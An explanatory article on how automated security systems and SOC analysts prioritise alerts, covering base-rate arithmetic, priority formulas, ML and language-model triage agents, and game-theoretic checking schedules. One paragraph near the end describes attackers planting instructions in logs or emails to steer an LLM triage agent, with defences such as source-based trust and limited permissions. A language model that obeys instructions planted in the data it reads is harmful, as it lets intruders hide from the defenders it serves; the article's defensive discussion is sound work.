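# How automated security systems divide their attention across many machines

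## What an automated defender watches and why it must choose

An automated defender is software that watches an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion and acts against intruders within limits its owner sets. A large organisation runs thousands of computers, and the programs that guard them raise more warnings than its staff and software can investigate properly. So a person or a program has to choose which warnings to investigate, which computers to inspect without a warning, when to act, and when to call a person.

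A defender watches machines and accounts. Machines include laptops, servers and, in a hospital, scanners and drug pumps. Accounts are the identities that people and programs use to log in. They matter as much as machines because an intruder with a stolen password may not need malicious software. Both leave records, called events, of activity such as a login, a program starting or a connection to another computer. A detector is a program that reads events and raises an alert, a warning about one event or machine, when something looks hostile. Some detectors look for behaviour that someone has listed in advance as forbidden, and others look for whatever is unusual for that user or machine. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) draws this distinction.

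Most alerts are false, but a real intrusion often sets off several. One might come when the intruder logs in at an odd hour, another when a program starts copying files, and a third from a server two steps away. The security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that monitors the organisation's systems and responds to intrusions. Its analysts group the alerts that they judge to belong to one intrusion into an incident. Triage is deciding which alerts to investigate first and which to close. A check is one investigation of one machine or alert, by software or by a person. If a check turns up something bad, the usual next step is containment, which means keeping the intruder from getting further while people work out what happened, for example by cutting the machine off from the network or disabling the account.

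### Four kinds of automated defender

The oldest and simplest kind is the playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that runs whenever a defined condition holds. When an employee reports a suspicious email, for example, a playbook might look up the links in it, delete the same message from everyone else's inbox and open a ticket. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) note in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that production playbooks already isolate machines, or wipe and reinstall them, with no person involved. In an older survey by SANS, a security training organisation, 52% of organisations had automated their response to phishing emails and 42% had automated the gathering of background data on alerts. The person who writes a playbook decides in advance, perhaps years earlier, what deserves a response.

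A trained detector with automatic containment keeps a playbook's fixed action but replaces the hand-written condition with a statistical model. Engineers fit the model to past examples of hostile and harmless activity. The model then scores each new event or machine, and above some threshold the software isolates the machine or disables the account. Vendors sell such systems and organisations run them, but it is hard to establish how many organisations let them act unattended. The *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which drew on 444 practitioners and 69 security leaders, reported that 79% of organisations used AI or machine learning but only 36% had integrated it. A separate SANS survey on AI put adoption of automated incident response at 39%, according to Swimlane's *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey*. Swimlane sells automation software, and the figure does not separate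 trained models from playbooks.

Earlier triage software learned to imitate how analysts had handled similar alerts, as *CORTEX* (2025) describes. Newer agents are language models, the technology behind chat assistants, with access to tools. An agent can search the logs, look up an account's history, run another search based on the first, and write up a conclusion. Companies such as Radiant Security and Dropzone AI sell these agents and advertise end-to-end investigation and large time savings, though these are advertising claims rather than measured results.

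*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent on 794 cases. The agent recognised 97.1% of the 475 real attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the 319 false alarms. According to the paper, experienced analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85–90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms, but these are general operational figures, not scores from the same cases. In the survey that Swimlane relays, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in AI's ability to detect or respond to threats.

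The last kind of defender learns the response itself. In reinforcement learning, a program acts by trial and error, receives a numerical reward after its actions, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to what it does next. Here the program trains on a simulated network with a simulated intruder, and the reward falls when users lose work or services go down. Such a defender might learn when to isolate a machine, when to reinstall it and when to leave it alone, without a person writing any of those rules. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed this work in 2023. They found that researchers had put far more effort into automating detection than into automating action, and that nobody had yet deployed such a system operationally. As far as Rice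 and colleagues know, learned response policies are still confined to simulators and small test networks in late 2026.

### A hospital group with 300 checks a day

Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 machines at five sites, and its SOC, counting both software and people, can carry out 300 checks a day. That is a fairly large number. According to the user study in *SherAgent* (2026), analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for a single high-severity alert, so 300 checks done by hand would take 50 to 100 hours, or roughly 6 to 13 people working eight-hour shifts.

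Every day the group's detector reads one million events, of which 10 are malicious. The detector is very good. It catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. The day's alerts then come to:

- real alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- total: about 1,010, of which about 10 are real

So an alert from this detector has roughly a 1% chance of being real, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of everything it reads. People find this surprising (Axelsson admits that he did), and the habit of overlooking how rare the thing being looked for is has a name, the base-rate fallacy. Bayes' theorem gives the general form. If p is the share of events that are malicious, d the share of malicious events that the detector catches and f the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags, then

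share of alerts that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

When p is 0.00001, harmless events outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one. The false-alarm rate f applies to the harmless events and the detection rate d to the malicious ones, so even a small f can produce more false alarms than real detections. Axelsson therefore concluded that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits what an intrusion detector can do.

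The SOC can look at 300 of the 1,010 alerts. If it picked them at random, it would find about three of the ten real ones. The table shows how that number changes with different detectors.

| Malicious events caught | Harmless events flagged | Alerts a day | Share real | Real alerts reached by 300 random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1,010 | 1% | 2.9 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,010 | 1% | 3.0 |
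| 99% | 0.05% | 510 | 2% | 5.8 |
| 70% | 0.01% | 107 | 7% | 7.0 |
| 99% | 0.001% | 20 | 50% | 9.9 |

Detecting every attack barely increases the number of real alerts that anyone sees. Cutting false alarms to a tenth more than doubles that number, even if the detector misses three attacks in ten.

The harm from reaching only three of ten real alerts depends on how many intruders caused them. If one intruder caused all ten, 300 random checks will miss all of them only about 3% of the time, and finding one may be enough to uncover the rest. If each alert came from a different intruder, seven intruders go unnoticed that day.

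The detector in the bottom row may be hard to build. Axelsson worked through a similar case, with a million records a day and 20 of them malicious, and found that an alert would be more likely real than false only if the false-alarm rate were about 1 in 100,000 or lower. He doubted that any detector could reach that rate and still catch at least half of the attacks, because a stricter threshold removes some true alerts along with the false ones. He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions rather than measurements.

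The measurements now available look worse than his assumptions. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at one real SOC. Only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, or between 2 and 13 a day, which is far below the hospital's 1%. Another 27% were attack attempts that led to no compromise, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. That 49% is hard to engineer away, because the rules had matched exactly what they were meant to match. Only knowledge of the business, such as whether an administrator had a reason to move certain files, could show that the activity was legitimate.

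Suppose the hospital group buys extra computing time, outside its 300 checks, and has a language-model agent with the *SIR-Bench* scores read all 1,010 alerts first. The agent would pass on nearly all the real ones and about 266 false ones, some 276 in total, which just fits within the 300 checks. This is a real improvement and probably the best argument for such agents, but it depends on test scores that may not carry over. Real attacks made up more than half of the test cases, compared with 1% of the hospital group's queue. On password-guessing attacks, the agent dismissed only 61% of false alarms, and at that rate 390 would come through, more than the group could check.

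The SOC would still have to choose what to check even if its alert queue were short. In this hospital, a detector that catches 99% of malicious events still misses about one every ten days, and a missed event raises no alert. The SOC can find it only by inspecting machines that look fine. If it spent all 300 daily checks on these inspections, it would reach each of the 10,000 machines once every 33 days.

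### What attention means for software

A program's attention means the limited resources it can use in a given period and what it uses them on. (This is unrelated to the "attention" inside a language model, which is a mathematical operation.) Attention is convenient to measure in checks, but each check uses several resources that run out at different times.

Computing time is the least scarce of these resources, though it is still limited, particularly when a language model has to read long records. Data queries are the next least scarce. To investigate an alert, software has to search stored logs, and a search across weeks of records from thousands of machines is slow and competes with every other search. Reusing earlier investigations would save some of this work, but more than half of the sample of 596 alerts that *SherAgent* examined had never occurred before.

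Analyst time is scarcer. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites more than 3,000 alerts a day at large enterprises, two-thirds of SOC teams unable to keep up, and organisations where nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. Automation can make this shortage worse. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine public bodies used AI agents to search government code for weaknesses. They identified 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, about £32 each. The work differs from alert triage but had the same bottleneck, because the agents generated candidates far faster than people could validate them. The teams concluded that what mattered was whether triage directed limited resources to the right places.

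Even with unlimited computing power, a defender would have to limit its disruptive actions to the number the organisation can bear. Isolating a machine disrupts the hospital whether or not an intruder was on it. If the group automatically isolated every machine with an alert, it could cut off up to 1,000 healthy machines a day, a tenth of everything it runs, to stop ten malicious events. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, warned that in medical and similar settings the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself. He offered this as a judgement, without figures, but the arithmetic above supports it.

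### Less time to choose

A backlog delays investigation as well as reducing coverage. If the hospital's SOC worked through its alerts in order of arrival, it would not reach the last of Monday's alerts until Thursday, and the delay would grow all week because 710 alerts are left over every day. But Rice and colleagues observe that an intrusion can spread from machine to machine in minutes.

Attackers' use of AI adds to this pressure. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote in a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), that AI makes attacks faster and more complex and shortens the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation. They advised organisations to assume that breaches will occur and to concentrate on fast containment and recovery. The statement gives no measurements,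 and the time it describes is the time before a break-in, not the time an intruder needs once inside. Still, less time to patch means more intrusions for the SOC to catch. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* quotes a speech prepared for 3 November 2026 by Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He described the prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents, because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a new scale.

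Governments and companies are responding with more automation. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* summarises one example, the UK's Cyber Shield, a five-year programme to build automated defence at national scale. Faster software shortens the wait. But if the hospital's malicious events doubled from ten to twenty, with the same detector and the same 300 checks, the SOC would have about 1,020 alerts to choose from, and choosing at random would leave about 14 of the 20 events unchecked that day.

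## Ranking alerts and machines

A SOC that can check only 300 of its 1,010 alerts will stop more damage if the important ones are at the front of the queue. The obvious method is to sort alerts by how suspicious they look, but that ignores how much harm the intruder could do and how long the check will take. A better rule compares the loss that a check prevents on average with the time it uses:

priority = probability of intrusion × loss avoided ÷ minutes needed

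The probability starts with the detector's confidence, and further evidence raises or lowers it. In the hospital group, an average alert has about a 1% chance of being real. The calculation is easiest in odds, and a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. If the same machine has also made a kind of connection that is ten times as common on compromised machines as on healthy ones, the odds rise to 10 to 99, or about 9%. Another clue of the same strength raises them to 100 to 99, or about 50%. This works only if the clues are independent, so two detectors that react to the same login count as one clue.

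The loss avoided is the difference between the damage if nobody looks and the damage if someone checks now. It depends on what the machine does, which accounts the intruder can reach from it, and the time left to act. A receptionist's computer becomes much more valuable to an intruder if an administrator has just logged in on it. If an intruder will finish encrypting a server's files in 20 minutes, a check that takes 30 minutes prevents very little of the damage.

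Suppose three alerts arrive together at the hospital:

| Alert | Probability | Loss avoided | Minutes | Priority (£ a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd login on the server that manages all accounts | 2% | £1,000,000 | 30 | 667 |
| Suspicious program on a reception computer | 60% | £5,000 | 5 | 600 |
| Suspicious attachment on a training laptop | 30% | £2,000 | 2 | 300 |

Ranking by probability alone puts the server last. An analyst with half an hour would then check the two small machines, avoid £3,600 of loss on average, and have 23 minutes left, which is not enough time to check the server. Checking the server first would avoid £20,000 of loss on average.

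The formula can go wrong when a single check uses most of the available time. If the server alert had a probability of 1.7%, its priority would be £567 a minute, just below the reception computer's. An analyst who had exactly 30 minutes and followed that order would again have too little time left to check the server. This hardly matters over a day of 300 checks, but it does near the end of a shift.

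The same arithmetic shows why a SOC should not close every alert below some fixed probability. Suppose the last alert that the hospital has time for today is worth £300 per minute of investigation. The server alert is then worth 30 minutes if the probability of an attack is above 0.9%, while for the reception computer's alert the probability must be above 30%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) makes the general point that a missed attack and a needless investigation do not cost the same.

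The parts of this formula appear in earlier work. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) gave each type of alert an investigation cost, each undetected attack a loss, and the defender a fixed budget. They also noted that attackers can exploit any fixed order of investigation. The newer systems described below mostly estimate whether an alert is real, and some also consider the importance of the machine, but none calculates the whole formula. Checking time is the hardest part to estimate. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) assumed that every alert takes equally long to check because they knew of no accepted way to estimate the time.

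### Scores that add up

One widely used method, risk-based alerting, dates from 2018 and spread through users of Splunk, a log-search product. Each alert adds points to the machine or account it concerns, with more points for severe alerts and for alerts on important machines. When the total for a period such as a day passes a threshold, an analyst looks at the machine and the alerts behind its score. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic may each be too ordinary to investigate, but together on one machine they suggest malicious software.

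SOCs that adopted the method reported large improvements. In one, the share of alerts that were real rose from 7% to 33%. These were anecdotes, and Uetz and colleagues ran what they describe as the first systematic test. They dropped the threshold and ranked every alert by a weighted average of five scores:

- the severity that the detection rule's author assigned
- the number of alerts on the same machine within about a minute
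- the number of different kinds of alert there within about an hour
- how rare the alert type was
- how irregular its timing was

The combined score was tested on eight datasets, with the weights for each dataset chosen from the other seven. The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so a random order would score 0.5. The combined score averaged 0.92, against 0.72 for sorting by severity. The difference was sometimes large at the top of the queue. In a dataset with 51 real alerts among 1,819, the combined score put 50 of the real ones in the top tenth, while sorting by severity would have put about 8 there.

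The best version scores each alert using the alerts before and after it, so it has to wait about half an hour, which is a drawback for a SOC that needs to act quickly. When Uetz and colleagues restricted it to earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75, barely better than severity. Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users. The eighth contained real activity from a company's servers, though the attack was staged, and the method did very well on it.

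Cumulative scores tend to overrate noisy machines. A misconfigured program can raise the same alert hundreds of times, which is why counting the different kinds of alert worked better than counting every alert. Cumulative scores also underrate an intruder who waits hours between steps, because the earlier points have expired by the time new ones arrive.

### Grouping alerts into incidents

Grouping software can shorten the alert queue by combining alerts into one incident when they share a machine, an account or an address, or occur close together in time. In one experiment in *CT0* (2026), joining alerts of the same type on the same machine within five minutes reduced 1,588,769 alerts to 47,064 groups. According to *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025), grouping may also expose threats that nobody would notice from a single alert.

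Grouping alerts badly can hide an intruder. If the software merges two intrusions, an analyst may deal with one and close both. If it splits one intrusion into five weak incidents, none may rank high enough for anyone to check. Adding every nearby alert to an existing incident can also keep a SOC looking at one suspect for too long.

The incidents still need an order. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe how Microsoft Defender ranks them for tens of thousands of customers. The software lists an incident's features, such as the detector that fired, the attack technique and whether a critical machine is involved. It then adds up

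rarity × repetition × hand-set weight

over all the features. Rarity is the logarithm of how uncommon the feature is across past incidents, so a feature found in one incident in 1,000 gets about 6.9 and one found in half of them gets about 0.7. Repetition has diminishing returns. In an incident of average length, a feature that occurs ten times counts 2.5 times as much as one that occurs once, and no amount of repetition can take it beyond three times. A noisy detector therefore cannot push an incident to the top simply by firing again and again.

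Microsoft's own evaluation covered 1,000 customer organisations. Security researchers reviewed each complete queue, without seeing any system's ranking, and chose the incidents that deserved attention first. The software's top ten matched their choices 92.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for sorting by severity and 13.7% for sorting by time. Without the hand-set weights, the software's figure was 79.3%. Since security researchers supplied both the weights and the reference answers, some of the agreement may reflect opinions they share. The evaluation also measured how urgent incidents were, not whether they were real. A real incident that does little harm can reasonably rank low, so the results don't show what share of real intrusions the software missed.

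### Unusual chains of events

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes older research systems, such as NoDoze, that ranked an alert by how unusual the events around it were. These systems needed detailed records of which program started which. They linked the events into a chain, such as a document starting a script that contacts an outside server, and compared each link with past activity to score how unusual the whole chain was. If one in 1,000 document openings starts a script, and one in 100 of those scripts contacts a new server, the whole chain occurs about once in 100,000 openings.

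Strange activity is often harmless. A yearly software upgrade may produce a chain that last appeared on the network twelve months ago, while an intruder who uses ordinary administrative tools may produce a common one. Evidence on simpler measures of rarity is discouraging. In tests by Uetz and colleagues, ranking by rare alert types was no better than chance on average. In some datasets, the attack set off so many alerts that its alert types became common, so the ranking put them last. Freitas and colleagues found that customers' own detection rules attach rare labels to unimportant alerts, and Microsoft's researchers use their hand-set weights mainly to reduce the influence of such features. Neither study tested whole chains, which carry more information than the rarity of one alert.

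### Learning from analysts' past verdicts

Analysts in a SOC already make thousands of decisions about alerts, and a classifier can learn from these to predict the next one. The AACT system, which Turcotte and colleagues built at the security company Sophos, calculates how often analysts recently investigated alerts of the same type, or alerts involving the same machine or account. It measures these rates over the past day, week and month, both for the customer concerned and across all customers. It also measures how new the alert type is for that customer. It then scores how likely an analyst is to open an investigation. The software can close alerts that score below a threshold, and it ranks the rest.

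Sophos reports that AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months of live use and closed 61% of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. In Sophos's training and evaluation data, analysts had investigated about 13% of alerts. If the live alerts were similar, and if the false-negative rate means the share of alerts deserving investigation that AACT closed, it wrongly closed roughly 5,700 alerts. Many of these may have belonged to incidents that other alerts revealed, so the number of missed intrusions could be much smaller.

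Such a classifier typically errs by treating alerts the same way after the reason for doing so has gone. If a scanner has caused harmless alerts for months and an intruder then takes it over, the classifier is likely to treat the alerts the intruder causes as harmless too.

### Language models that gather evidence first

A language model ranks alerts poorly when it sees only the alert itself. *CT0* gave a trained model little more than the alert type and a rough count, and let it choose a quarter of the alert groups for review. The model kept 6.0% of the groups that belonged to attacks, while a random choice would have kept about 25%. Choosing the groups with the most alerts kept 42.4%.

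Agents that search the logs have more evidence, and some systems divide the task among several agents. *CORTEX* has one agent choose the line of investigation, others fetch evidence, and another reach the verdict. The verdict is based on the alert and whatever the agents find, and it comes with written reasons that an analyst can inspect.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network and tested agents on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The agents, all using GPT-4.1, missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common designs they used. The simplest design, a few searches followed by a decision, did best.

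Records of the agents' work suggest that they dismissed attack alerts because they tended to treat an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless, even though they might have searched for the wrong thing. One approach dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one found something. Asking an agent to review its own answer made the results worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

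Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one agent investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge decides. Before closing an alert, AIDA must either find positive evidence that the activity was harmless or search thoroughly. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the five simpler approaches. At about 11 cents an alert, AIDA would cost roughly $110 a day for the hospital's 1,010 alerts.

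The debate between agents may matter less than it appears from these figures. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone and the full system each missed 4 of 54 attack alerts. Adding the challenger and judge reduced false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as much text.

The test was also easier than it looks, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that produced no harmless alerts in the sample. Passing on only those 220 would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could be sure of this in advance, but Uetz and colleagues used the same recording, and their count of alerts per machine ranked the real alerts from one detector almost perfectly. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary agents can fail badly, but weaker evidence that an elaborate agent beats a simple score.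 AIDA also missed one of the two alerts about an intruder gaining administrator rights. Two alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the priority formula would give such alerts great weight.

A second test, in *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), used real alerts from a large company's SOC. The agent follows a written triage guide, which a language model rewrites based on the agent's mistakes. The system accepts a guide only if the agent using it catches every threat among 100 past alerts, and it ranks accepted guides by how many alerts the agent classifies correctly. Chen and colleagues tested the accepted guides on 150 later alerts of each of four kinds, with the same model without a guide as the baseline. The shares of harmless alerts closed can be calculated from the accuracies they report.

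| Kind of alert | Threats in test | Threats missed without guide | Threats missed with guide | Harmless alerts closed without guide | Harmless alerts closed with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 2% | 0% | 11% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 23% | 19% | 68% | 76% |
| Stolen login credentials | 19 | 17% | 0% | 51% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 0% | 0% | 88% | 98% |

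The guide helped, but despite a perfect score on past alerts, the agent missed almost one in five threats among suspicious programs. The zero in the bottom row is weak evidence because it is based on only five threats. An agent that misses a third of all threats would still catch all five about one time in eight.

### Where the inputs go wrong

The biggest problem with these miss rates is that the labels behind them come from analysts' decisions. Chen and colleagues count an alert as a threat if the company's analysts escalated it, and AACT learns from what Sophos's analysts did. A system can therefore match every one of the analysts' decisions and still miss every intrusion they miss. Automation can make these misses harder to notice, because once the software closes a type of alert by itself, analysts no longer see examples that might change their minds.

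The five expert engineers who labelled the *SIR-Bench* cases agreed on 94.2% of triage decisions before discussing the rest. A miss rate of 1% or 2% is smaller than their initial 5.8% disagreement, so it should be treated as a rough estimate.

Chen and colleagues propose checking a sample of the alerts that the software has closed, which is sensible but slow. If the software closes 700 of the hospital's alerts a day and one in 1,000 of those is real, checking 20 a day would find a mistake about once every 50 days.

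Asset values are another weak point. If the hospital's inventory still lists the account server as a test machine worth £5,000, its priority falls from £667 a minute to about £3, and no improvement in the detector will bring it back to the front. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking depends on complete and consistent asset labels, which are uncommon in Defender's data but raise an incident's score considerably when present. Uetz and colleagues left asset values out of their experiment as too subjective. Chen and colleagues add that priorities change with the business, so last year's inventory may now be wrong. The hospital could start with a short list of its most important servers and accounts, with a named owner for each, which is easier to maintain than a value for all 10,000 machines.

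Most scores rank alerts well but are not probabilities, so multiplying them by a loss does not give a meaningful expected loss. Uetz and colleagues scale each of their scores to average about 0.5, although only about 1% of alerts are real in some datasets. Using 0.5 as the probability for an alert with a 1% chance of being real would inflate its priority fifty times. Microsoft's display score is a sum of features, though its maximum of 100 makes it easy to mistake for a percentage.

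A SOC can convert scores into probabilities by counting how many past alerts with similar scores were real. If 500 past alerts scored around 0.8 and 15 of them were real, the probability to use is 3%. This method needs reliable verdicts and will never be very precise. In the three-alert example, if the server's true probability is 1.8% instead of 2%, it ties with the reception computer. Putting two nearly equal alerts in the wrong order usually does little harm. Errors that change a priority by a factor of ten or more are more serious.

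Language models read logs, emails and tickets as text, and an intruder can write some of that text. Older scoring methods mostly avoid this problem. Sasha Slankamenac of the company Dariel, quoted by IT-Online, warns that attackers may insert instructions or try to push an agent towards a particular action. He recommends basing trust in each input on its source and limiting the agent's permissions. The tests above give little evidence of how often such manipulation would succeed, because Tsegai and colleagues replayed recorded attacks not aimed at a language model, and Chen and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with the alerts their system learns from.

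The priority formula offers some protection if the language model supplies only the probability and ordinary software looks up the machine's value. For important machines, the SOC can also set a minimum probability that the model cannot override. With a minimum of 1%, the alert on the hospital's account server would keep a priority of at least £333 a minute whatever the intruder wrote in the logs, which is still higher than the training laptop's. But the SOC would also have to check more harmless alerts from that server.

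## Dividing checks when attackers adapt and evidence changes

Under the priority formula, a SOC estimates the probability of an intrusion and then acts on it, but the SOC's own habits can change that probability by influencing which targets intruders choose. Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, give the example of a SOC that investigates alerts only from its most valuable systems. An attacker who learns this can evade detection indefinitely by staying on the less valuable ones.

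Probabilities also change because every check produces evidence. If a machine looked suspicious but has since passed three inspections, the next check is probably better used on another machine. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately, using game theory for attackers who adapt and models of changing belief for evidence that accumulates.

### Checking at random, with chosen odds

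A Stackelberg security game models a defender who moves first by committing to a probability of checking each target. The attacker observes those probabilities, but not which target the defender will check today, and attacks whichever target offers the most on average. Such games already help protect physical sites. *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets* (Liu, Di and colleagues, 2019) mentions their use for checkpoints and patrol routes at Los Angeles International Airport and for US Coast Guard patrol schedules.

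Suppose a defender has three systems, worth 10, 5 and 2, and can check one of them each day. A check always catches an intruder who is there, and a caught intruder gains nothing. Whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses, which makes the game zero-sum. If the defender checks a system with probability c, an attack on it gains value × (1 − c) on average. The attacker picks the largest gain in each row:

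| Defender's rule | Attack on the 10 | Attack on the 5 | Attack on the 2 | Attacker's best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always check the top system | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Equal chances | 6.67 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| Chances in proportion to value | 4.12 | 3.53 | 1.76 | 4.12 |
| 2/3 for the top system, 1/3 for the second | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |

Choosing at random doesn't help by itself. Checking each system with equal probability does worse than always checking the top system, because it leaves the top system unguarded two days in three and uses a third of the checks on a system worth 2.

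The defender does best by choosing odds that give the attacker the same expected gain from either of the top two systems. If attacking the top system gained more, the defender could reduce the attacker's best gain by moving some checks to it from the second, and the reverse is also true. So the defender needs 10(1 − c) = 5c, where c is the probability of checking the top system, which gives c = 2/3. The third system gets no checks because, even unchecked, it gives the attacker only 2, less than the expected gain from either of the others.

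The same reasoning works for any number of systems and checks. The defender checks every system worth more than some level L with probability 1 − L/value, and chooses L so that the probabilities add up to the number of checks available. With two checks a day in the example, L falls to 1.25 and the probabilities become 87.5%, 75% and 37.5%, so the third system is now checked some of the time.

The defender has to choose which system to check each day at random. A fixed rotation of top, top, second would have the right proportions, but an attacker who noticed it would strike the top system every third day, when the defender was checking the second.

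The result of 3.33 depends on the model's assumptions. If each check catches only 80% of intruders, the defender does best by checking the top system three-quarters of the time, and the attacker then gains 4. The model also assumes that each system's value is independent of the others, which is rarely true of a network. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (Wang and Shroff, 2017) analyzes a network of 20 computers in which the failure of either of two particular computers causes a loss of 39, but the failure of both splits the network and causes a loss of 238. For a second pair, the losses are 75 each and 142 together. A defender who adds up the separate values (78 and 150) would protect the first pair only 34% of the time, compared with 63% using the true values. By the same arithmetic, an attacker could gain about 157 by attacking the first pair if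 the defender made this mistake, compared with 89 otherwise.

### From systems to alerts

A security operations center (SOC) mostly chooses which alerts to investigate, rather than which systems to check. An attacker can choose an attack partly for the alerts it will raise, and may prefer one whose alerts will get lost among many false alarms.

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017) let the defender randomise the order in which it investigates types of alert. Each day, it investigates every alert of one type before moving on to the next, until time runs out. Suppose the hospital group has 300 checks a day and gets 250 false alarms of each of two types. If it always starts with type A, it investigates every A alert but only 50 B alerts, so it catches an attacker who raises a single B alert about 20% of the time. If it tosses a coin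 each morning to decide which type comes first, it catches an attack of either type about 60% of the time.

The model assumes the defender knows how many false alarms to expect and how likely each attack is to raise each type of alert. It also assumes the attacker can infer the defender's policy. Laszka and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. For example, an attacker may be able to obtain the same software.

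Under a strict order, if type A comes first and jumps to 1,000 alerts, it takes all 300 checks and type B gets none. To prevent this, *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) adds a limit on the time each type can use. With a limit of 150 checks each, a surge in type A would still leave 150 checks for type B.

Yan and colleagues applied this to staff who look at medical records without a good reason. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff opened records about 1.8 million times on a typical workday, which raised more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy officials could review. In the model, each potential snooper knows the auditing policy and either picks one record to open or decides that the risk isn't worth it. Checks can therefore prevent misuse as well as catch it. In tests on six weeks of Vanderbilt's logs and on 1,000 credit applications, the method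 did better than simpler rules that ignored how people would respond.

Schlenker and colleagues developed the Cyber-alert Allocation Game in consultation with the US Air Force. It sorts alerts by severity and by the system they come from, and assigns them to analysts who differ in speed and expertise. Planning with averages can produce assignments that no analyst could complete. If each alert takes an analyst 40% of a shift, the average works out to 2.5 alerts a shift, but the analyst can finish only two, so no random mixture of real schedules averages more than two. The game's solution has to exclude such impossible plans, which makes it harder to compute.

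All three groups proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the problem grows. They therefore use approximations or methods that work well on typical cases. The games also cover only a single period, but an attacker who watches what the SOC did this morning and how many alerts it still has waiting could choose a better moment to strike.

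### A policy that responds to today's alerts

Tong and colleagues wanted a defence against that kind of attacker. In their game, the attacker sees every waiting alert, every past investigation and the defender's policy, but not the defender's next random choice. The defender sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting. Its policy uses those counts to divide the budget among the types, so it can respond when, for example, one type has unusually few alerts.

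There are too many such policies to compare one by one. Tong and colleagues start with a simple policy for each side and calculate each side's best random mixture of the policies found so far. They train one neural network to find a strong attack against the defender's mixture, and another to find a strong defence against the attacker's. They add both to the collection and repeat until neither side gains much. In their experiments this took fewer than 15 rounds.

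A test of the method used recorded network traffic and Suricata, a free intrusion detector. Alerts from seven kinds of attack were mixed with about 92,000 false alerts every half-hour, and in one setting the defender could check 1,000 alerts. The learned policy did 50% better than splitting checks equally between alert types. The equal split did much better than following Suricata's own priority order, which an attacker could evade by choosing attacks that raise low-priority alerts.

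The number of checks needed to catch an attack depends on how many of the alerts of a given type are real. A password-guessing attack raised 1,230 alerts of a type that also produced about 7,200 false ones, so five random checks of that type would catch it more often than not. A web attack raised only six alerts among about 1,600 false ones, so around 185 checks would be needed for an even chance of catching it. A policy trained on these numbers can take the difference into account, which a severity ranking does not.

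In a second test, on credit card fraud, the learned policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives, which included the methods of Laszka and Yan. Those two sometimes did worse than an equal split, because they plan for one period at a time while the attacker adapts between periods. (Neither could handle the larger intrusion test at all.)

The normal traffic in these tests came from only ten desktop computers, and Tong and colleagues multiplied the number of false alerts by 100 to imitate a larger network. An attack counted as caught if the defender investigated any one of its alerts, which is generous because real investigations often reach the wrong verdict. The attacker in the main test was a trained neural network, so a cleverer attacker might have done better. Later work such as *SAC-AP* (2022) keeps much the same game but replaces the learning algorithm.

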